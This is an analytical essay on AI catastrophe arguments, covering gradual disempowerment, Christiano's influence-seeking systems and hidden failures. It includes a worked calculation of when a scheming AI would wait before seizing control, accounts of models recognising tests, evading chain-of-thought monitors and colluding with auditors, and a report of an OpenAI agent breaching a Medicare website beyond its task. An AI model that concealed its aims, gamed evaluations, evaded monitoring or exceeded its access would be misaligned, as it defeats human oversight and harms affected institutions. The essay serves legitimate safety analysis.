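Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people may live well, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. When it is absolute, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

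### The economy, culture and the state

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people can, including any new work that automation creates. Employers would have strong reasons to switch. They can copy an AI system as often as they like, it never gets tired, and it comes without the taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers. The change could reinforce itself. If students expect AI to do most translation by the time they graduate, fewer of them will learn to translate, and employers will have to rely on AI even more.

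Wages might give little warning that workers are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, probably because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable until too little of it is left. The model describes only one possible future, but it shows that rising wages would not prove that workers' position was secure.

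People without jobs could still receive money from shares or from the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning shares would preserve much influence, and cite English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment, since many of those landowners remained rich. Absolute disempowerment would require AI systems to outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities.

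*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of this harsher outcome, in which people lose their jobs because of widespread AI use and then cannot afford to survive. People would notice that they couldn't afford food, so if gradual disempowerment is inconspicuous, it is inconspicuous earlier, while they are still comfortable and have enough influence to change course.

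In culture, the argument concerns which ideas survive. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that AI models can pass on a pattern that nobody designed.

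Human culture could meanwhile seem to flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better artistic tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence within modern states. Similarly, people might produce more art and music than before while AI shapes most of what the public sees, hears and believes.

Governments have also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who may refuse an order to shoot. AI-run police would not refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. Meanwhile, crime could fall and public services could improve. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass,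 how to write them, and what existing laws mean.

### Why one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these institutions can do harm as easily as good. It can do good when one institution keeps another in check. If companies stop needing workers, for example, voters could elect a government that taxes the companies and shares out the money. But companies can also use their profits to sway both governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many governments eventually restricted smoking against the industry's wishes, so a check can still work after a long delay.

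A more original part of this view is that solving a problem in one institution may create a problem in another. People who lose their wages also lose the economic influence they had over the state as taxpayers. If the government then supports them, they come to depend on it, which gives it economic influence over them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they could read and say.

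Some writers think one part of society would fail first. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because people's values determine how they govern the state and the economy. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but cites only one work, from 2014, which is far too little evidence for such a large claim. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes hypothetical governments that rush to help whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. This is speculation about the middle of the century, but it fits what Boin and colleagues say about the limits of political attention.

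People could lose influence in this way without any AI system seeking power. A company adopts AI to cut costs, a government to keep up with its rivals, and a lonely person for companionship. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Searching for hostile AI would not reveal the problem, and there might not even be a mistake to find, because each decision could be reasonable for the person who made it.

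Jedlička objects that this is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Roland was writing about weapons, which armies have often had strong reasons to adopt, so his metaphor leaves room for pressure to adopt a technology. But it draws attention to decisions that Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat as responses to incentives. Jedlička thinks those decisions will depend on how people interpret AI, and that a society that felt it was losing control would fight about it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and resist, and they believe intervention is still possible. They disagree with Jedlička about how much resistance to expect once companies and governments benefit from AI, which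 neither side has measured.

### A state that needs its taxpayers less

An invented example shows how people could lose leverage, the ability to put pressure on a government by refusing to cooperate, without losing any rights. A state draws 80% of its revenue from taxing workers. As AI companies earn more, the workers' share falls by 5 percentage points a year, so after $t$ years it is

$$s_t = 80 - 5t.$$

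Workers' share of the state's revenue falls from 50% in year 6 to 45% in year 7, but everyone still has the same right to vote.

Suppose also that total revenue starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year, reaching about 195 in year 7. Workers then pay about 88, up from 80 at the start, and the state has nearly twice as much to spend on schools and hospitals. Workers would see no sign of a problem in their tax bills or public services. But if they had all refused to pay in year 0, the state would have had only 20 left. If they all refused in year 7, it would still have about 107, more than its entire original budget.

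Nothing special happens when the share falls below half. A state used to spending 195 would still find it very painful to lose 88, so workers in year 7 would have less leverage than before, but it would still be substantial. The example also does not show how the government would behave. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. As long as elections can remove a government, people have influence that does not depend on their taxes. The danger is greater if the government also stops needing human police and officials, because then fewer people could refuse to help it ignore an election.

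Kulveit and colleagues look for real-world evidence in rentier states, which live mainly on income from outside, such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it weakens the parallel, because citizens who live comfortably but have little say would be a closer match for relative disempowerment. Oil revenue does not always leave citizens with little say. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and still taxes its workers.

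How much influence people have now is also separate from whether they will keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki write $H_{\text{agency}}$ for people's effective influence, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A second quantity, $Q_{\text{agency}}$, is low when a permanent loss of influence is likely. A country under foreign occupation might have a low $H$ but a high $Q$ if its people could expect to regain their freedom. In the tax example, $H$ might still be high in year 7, although $Q$ had been falling since the start. The symbols are shorthand, not measurements, and they don't specify how influence is divided among people or which kinds matter most.

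### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody's values are or what they did next, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. For conversations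 with at least moderate potential, the second model also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user expressing regret.

| Type | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance. | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
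| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life. | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. That estimate holds only if the chatbot resembles Claude, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ considerably between companies. Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people discussed personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software development.

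The ratings are less reliable than they first appear. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate". The study could also miss harm, because people may never realise that their beliefs are false, or may regret something without telling the chatbot.

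Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers could not determine which explanation is right.

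### From individuals to whole societies

These results are far from showing that humanity is losing influence. Someone who believes a chatbot's false claims still has a vote, and the government still needs their taxes. Conversely, a worker who loses her job to AI may have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, so she would not count as situationally disempowered even though she has lost economic leverage.

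The study also found some of the lowest rates of disempowerment in software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations and is the kind of work that companies may be most eager to automate. But if AI replaced most programmers, that would be the loss of implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The rates in these conversations, whether low or high, are therefore not strong evidence about the society-wide claim. Evidence for that claim would have to come from institutions, for example a sustained fall in the share of national income that goes to workers. The long-run American figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite show no such fall.

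Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces workers, people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If those who use AI tend to adopt judgements from it that don't reflect their own values, more and more important work will express those judgements. This could happen, but the study did not follow teams or measure what they produced. It examined conversations one at a time, so it also cannot show whether a person became more dependent over time.

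The users' ratings are more relevant to whether people could lose influence while life seems to improve. Users gave a higher proportion of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Their ratings were lower when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or used its wording and regretted it. A company that trained its AI to earn approval might therefore worsen the problem without knowing it, although the ratings cannot show whether the same users would have preferred a different answer.

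Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and chose among them using a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither substantially increased the rate of disempowering replies nor reduced it.

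## The view that the danger lies in failures that stay hidden

In the failures described so far, most of the facts are public, even if few people put them together. Anyone can look up how much tax workers pay or how fast companies are automating. Some writers worry more about failures in which the harm or its cause stays hidden, so that even a careful observer would see nothing wrong until the damage occurred, perhaps all at once.

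A failure might stay hidden because an AI system conceals its aims, because nobody has noticed a fault, or because many systems share a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions. These cases need different remedies. For example, closer inspection will usually reveal an unnoticed fault, but a system that conceals its aims may behave well whenever it expects to be inspected.

### Systems that hide their aims

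In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI systems pursue the measures people give them, but those measures turn out to be bad. In the second, some systems pursue their own aims and only appear to do what people want.

In Christiano's argument, training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If it produces a system that seeks influence, either for its own sake or as a means to an unintended goal, that system would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Its scores would therefore look the same as those of a system with the intended goal.

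Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason for concern is that influence is useful for a huge variety of goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. A reason for comfort is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. But if the goal is still slightly wrong at that point, more training could raise the system's scores either by correcting the goal or by making the system seek influence a little more. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He has no experiment to support these judgements.

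Attempts to remove AI systems that seek influence could backfire. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. People can detect the pretence only while they understand something the system does not. Once AI can outthink them, they will need other AI systems to check for it, and training might make those systems seek influence too.

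For a long time, these systems would be useful, earning money for their owners and giving politicians sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People would broadly understand the danger but disagree about its size, and prevention might be expensive.

Eventually, society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Until then, a system that seeks influence does best by cooperating, because people could recover from its misbehaviour and remove it. After that, it may gain more by taking what it can. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is weakest. A few systems stop behaving as intended, which worsens the crisis, and more systems do the same. The collapse might take only days, after years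 of growing dependence had made recovery impossible.

The ending could also be quiet. Christiano imagines military leaders who find that their automated forces ignore an order. They try to respond, but their response relies on the same kind of system.

### Why such a system might wait

A system that expects people to catch it has a reason to behave well until they can't. To use invented numbers, suppose that a system would have a 5% chance of seizing control if it tried today, and that people would shut it down if it failed. In ten years, when it runs much of the economy, its chance would be 60%. If $s$ is the probability that it will still be in use by then, waiting is better for the system if

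$$s \times p_{\text{later}} > p_{\text{now}}.$$

With $s$ at 50%, the system has a 30% chance of success if it waits, compared with 5% if it acts now. Better monitoring today would lower $p_{\text{now}}$ and so make waiting more attractive. Monitoring would still protect people while it worked, but they could infer little about what the system would do later from the fact that it had not yet made an attempt.

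The result depends heavily on $s$. If companies replace their models every few months, $s$ might be 2%, and waiting would give the system only a 1.2% chance. The system would do better to act now, when people would probably stop it and learn from the attempt. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *How we measure alignment*, from December, already refers to the safety documents for GPT-6.2. A system might still wait if it expected its successors to share its aims.

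The argument also assumes that the system has a stable goal that spans years and can estimate its chances of success fairly well. A system whose goal covered only its current task, or that overestimated its chances, would give people an early warning.

### When there would be few warning shots

Christiano points out that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Some researchers who compare stories of AI takeover have generalized this point, arguing that the number of warning shots depends on how well quick fixes work.

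The most dangerous case is one in which quick fixes work on weak AI systems but fail on strong ones. Each apparent success makes people more confident, so they hand over more decisions. Meanwhile, the systems may learn from the fixes to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that people can detect. If quick fixes never worked, accidents would keep happening in public and people might well slow down or stop, whereas there would be no catastrophe if people could always correct systems as they went along.

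Warning shots would be rarest if AI systems learned to plan far ahead before they learned to want what people want. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a factory colludes with its auditors, and people discover the fraud and tighten their checks. If the AI systems running the factory and the audit had foreseen being caught, they would not have colluded, and people would have had no reason to tighten their checks.

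Some systems would probably not be this far-sighted. Companies want to sell AI systems as soon as they are profitable, which will probably be before the systems can reason so well about whether they would be detected. Clumsier systems would then cause visible accidents first. This is roughly what happened in 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents took actions that users had not intended. Small warnings are common at present, but they come from systems that did not wait, so they are weak evidence about whether a more capable system would wait.

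It may also be hard for every copy of a system to keep up a pretence. If each of 1,000 copies had a 0.1% chance of acting too early, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one slip would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

But copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so the chances would not be independent. If one copy waited, most of the others probably would too.

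The argument also assumes that warning shots help. They would not help much if people fixed only the particular fault and carried on as before. And if harms accumulate as Kasirzadeh fears, many accidents could leave society worse off than a few.

### Faults that nobody sees

A failure can also go unnoticed when nothing is trying to hide it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an example from OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to continue a piece of text in a way that people would rate highly. They also penalised the model for straying too far from natural language. If $r$ is the predicted rating, $D$ measures how far the model has strayed, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, they wanted the model to maximise

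$$r - \beta D.$$

While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was that the model maximised

$$-r - \beta D.$$

The model therefore kept writing natural English while being trained to get the lowest ratings it could. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

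The people who rated the text had presumably seen what was happening, but they had no way to stop it, and the people who could have stopped it hadn't noticed. The paper recommends something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

This error did no lasting damage, and anyone who read a page of the output would have recognised it. The same paper describes a subtler fault. The researchers trained another model to summarise texts, and it mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from online posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for the posts and 84% of the time for the articles. Copying made the summaries more accurate, but the researchers had hoped for a different kind of quality. They suspected that some raters had checked mainly for copying because that check was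 quick, and they admitted that they had failed to detect this.

To cause a catastrophe, such a fault would have to remain in a system that controlled something vital until the damage was irreversible. Neither of these faults came close. The summariser is the more worrying precedent, because nothing in its scores indicated a problem. But once the researchers checked, they could measure the copying directly, and the model did nothing to stop them.

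### Flaws that many systems share

Part of the danger in Christiano's story does not depend on hidden aims. AI systems learn from examples and may behave badly in conditions unlike those examples. A large shock could put many of them in such conditions at once. As some fail, conditions become more unusual for the rest, and frightened people start to make mistakes too.

Suppose that ten power companies use AI to balance supply and demand, and each company's system fails on one day in 1,000. (The figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten systems fail on a given day is

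$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{10} = 10^{-30},$$

which is negligible. If all ten systems come from the same model and fail only in the same rare weather, the probability is 1 in 1,000, or about once every three years. Each company's own safety record would look the same in both cases. To discover the danger, somebody would have to compare the companies' systems, or test all ten in the same strange weather. A trial lasting a few months would probably miss it.

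A flaw could also lie in how systems respond to one another. Two countries might each have military AI that obeys its commanders perfectly but misjudges what the other side's AI will do. Tests of either system alone would not reveal the problem, so it might first appear in a real confrontation.

Real systems are rarely as uniform as the ten in the example. Companies set up the same model in different ways, and many keep backups or staff who can take over. Uniformity can also help, because once someone finds a shared flaw, a single correction may fix it everywhere. A catastrophe is most plausible where companies have given up their backups and the flaw first appears in an emergency.

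### Models that recognise tests

Developers test AI models partly to find out whether the models have hidden aims. The results are less informative if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study of this problem in September 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, describes an experimental OpenAI training run in which researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Signs that the model thought it might be in a test rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

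The researchers also edited the models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and less common when they inserted such remarks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as direct evidence that a model's awareness of a test can change the test's result.

The rise to 20.6% comes from a single experimental run and includes only what the model wrote. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and behave no differently. Hobbhahn says it is unclear how far researchers can trust the other 80% of cases. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has similarly warned that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

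Telling a model that it is being tested can sharply reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and it covers one obviously artificial task.

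OpenAI found the reverse in a study of six of its own models, published the same month. It compared how often they respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in a test far more often there (57.0% to 83.7% of cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use).

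The models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study shows that evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. OpenAI adds that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

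This is reassuring about everyday misbehaviour, but much less so about hidden aims. A system waiting for a rare opportunity would behave well in both tests and ordinary work, so comparing the two would not expose it.

Researchers are trying to measure the problem better and to build tests that models are less likely to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the researchers measured. One promising method is to have a new model continue real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in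 real use. But OpenAI cautions that small inconsistencies can still give a simulation away, and that more capable models are better at spotting them.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

If tests become less reliable, developers can monitor models in real use. One of the main ways to do this is to read a model's chain of thought, which may reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it.

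OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it escaped detection while misbehaving.

In most of those tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection, so the results show ability rather than inclination. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would explain the difference, but to the extent that the flags came from reading the model's reasoning, so would Astra being harder to monitor. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, but it accepts that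 developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

The trend seems to have continued with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document as saying that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. He predicts that the method will soon have little value where it matters most, but grants that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some sabotage attempts.

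New model designs could speed up the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm about Astra's "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its processing without writing it down. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Models would then be opaque whether or not they had hidden aims.

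### The Medicare incident

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take people to notice an AI system's misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the break-in, using documents the government released in November.

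| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline. | 88 |
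| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |

The length of the detection delay depends on who needed to know. It was at most 54 days for OpenAI, which could restrict its agents. For Services Australia, which could close the website, it was 84 days until staff read the email and 88 until they confirmed the problem. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI knew. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have spoken up much sooner. A legal duty to report might have shortened that part of the delay, but better detection by OpenAI would not have.

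The breach was far from a catastrophe. The website was an old system, separate from the rest of Medicare, that gave researchers access to aggregate figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had deleted data or kept its access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Because nothing irreversible was under way, people did not lose the chance to act while they were unaware of the breach.

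The agent does not appear to have hidden what it did, so the incident is an unnoticed fault rather than evidence of hidden aims. The government still missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered investigators to find out why. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI itself discovered the breach only after a later accident had become public. Its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company then began the review of billions of past runs that uncovered the earlier breach.

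The company could at least reconstruct the breach because it had kept records, an advantage over the colonists who could not measure their soil. But searching those records is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search old records for misbehaviour. A company with less money or less reason to look might have found nothing.

One breach of a minor website cannot show how often this happens, or how well a country protects its power grid. But a delay of nearly three months would be more than enough time for a fast, hidden failure, such as the backdoor that thousands of companies install overnight. The known extent of the problem also grew after the first announcement. In September, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared to be entirely normal. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents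 accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public.

The incident did serve as a small warning shot. The Australian government set up a taskforce and began considering a rule that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. For the first 83 days, however, only OpenAI could have given that warning.

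## The view that such failures would be corrected or would not be catastrophic

The Medicare breach was discovered before it did lasting damage. Many sceptics expect that people would likewise notice and correct slow or hidden AI failures, or at worst recover from them. Others doubt that a slow failure would ruin humanity because they expect a sudden AI takeover to do so first.

### Whether time and good advice would be enough

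The researcher Ozzie Gooen finds both *What failure looks like* and *Gradual Disempowerment* speculative and hand-wavy. He sees no clear steps from widespread capable AI to humanity losing control, and no account of which factors decide the outcome. AI systems may be better than people at coordinating and at managing complicated institutions, and if so, life could improve a great deal. Gooen accepts that inequality might grow, but argues that humanity as a whole would not lose control just because some people became much richer than others.

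Gooen expects things to go fine if people can generally control AI systems and the systems reason well about the world, without large gaps. For example, a company's directors who wanted to tell an AI system to maximise profits within the law could first ask it to forecast the consequences. If it forecast ruined farmland, they would see the problem in time to change the instruction. Some directors might ignore the warning, but Gooen thinks that if a few reckless people could ruin the world, the danger would be so obvious that others would step in. This argument is less convincing when nearly everyone contributes to the harm.

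Tom Davidson also argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be resisting. People who are gradually losing influence would have years to study the problem as it developed, and could use AI to help. However, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual harms are harder to recognise and to trace to a cause, so people might spend many of those years not knowing what to study.

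Davidson also expects power to end up with a small elite. Even if AI did all the work, people would own the companies and could have AI invest their profits, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. Most people might lose influence, but the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have truthful AI assistants to warn them that they were next. There would be perhaps several dozen of these leaders, few enough that they could probably agree to stop. Davidson guesses that if researchers solve alignment, a future in which everyone is still disempowered is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

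This changes the description of the catastrophe more than it reduces the danger. If nobody could ever remove the elite, the result would be the kind of permanent tyranny that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Income from shares is also less secure than wages. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments.

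Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that leaders control their institutions as firmly as Davidson assumes. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over tax rates or spending. Similarly, a ministry's AI might serve the ministry's interests while the minister signed whatever it produced. The monarchy is a poor example of a quiet loss of power, though, because English kings lost much of theirs through rebellion, and Charles I knew he was losing his.

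People might also prefer not to hear the truth. An AI system that gives its users what they want will not necessarily make them wiser, and the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that people sometimes like conversations that could disempower them. Davidson develops this into his strongest case against his own view, a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of those who don't, even if the AI serves them imperfectly. They come to believe whatever justifies this, for instance that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals, or that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter. They then choose AI products that play down the danger, and dismiss warnings from more truthful systems as attacks on their way of life. Those who refuse to take part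 control less of the economy every year.

This story supplies some of the steps that Gooen found missing, and Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected. But it still requires nearly everyone to go along, including people with much to lose.

Gooen suggests finding out who is right by giving the most widely used AI services an exam of wisdom. If these services kept getting better at programming but no better at foreseeing the long-term effects of what users asked for, his optimism would be misplaced. It would be worse still if accurate warnings were available but customers kept switching to products that didn't give them. Gooen's opponents need measurements too. One believed that ordinary people had been losing hope and agency for decades, but admitted that he had never found a satisfactory way to measure this.

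### Whether institutions would have time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should think of AI as they think of other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, but in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that its benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. A new capability has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan calls these stages invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene.

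On this view, AI could improve very quickly while changing society only slowly. The guide points out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and people may since have begun to rely on AI much more.

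One of the guide's own examples shows how suddenly a barrier can disappear. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose a model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn anything or make a decision. If companies delegate decisions through similar software updates, they may skip the slow stage at which somebody would have asked whether delegating was a good idea.

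AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, this is a better argument against a sudden upheaval than against a creeping failure. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to automate many kinds of work, including most of the decisions that someone like Apple's Tim Cook makes. If AI eventually makes most of the important decisions, slow adoption would only delay the loss of human influence.

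Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on institutions adapting well. They want governments to build resilience so that they can respond to harms nobody predicted, and the guide says they should have made it clearer that this applies to diffuse harms as well as potentially catastrophic ones. They have good reason not to rely on prediction. Chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery seems to contribute to a user's delusions, surprised most observers. AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, had not happened when they wrote. But if harms are this hard to predict, officials may not know which changes to look for.

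In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. They say their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a company before using AI. In their view, safety depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how resilient society is. They also say that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and partly blame "sclerosis" in the American federal government. This reluctance is a problem for the view that institutions would correct creeping failures, because officials already know about the dangers they are failing to act on.

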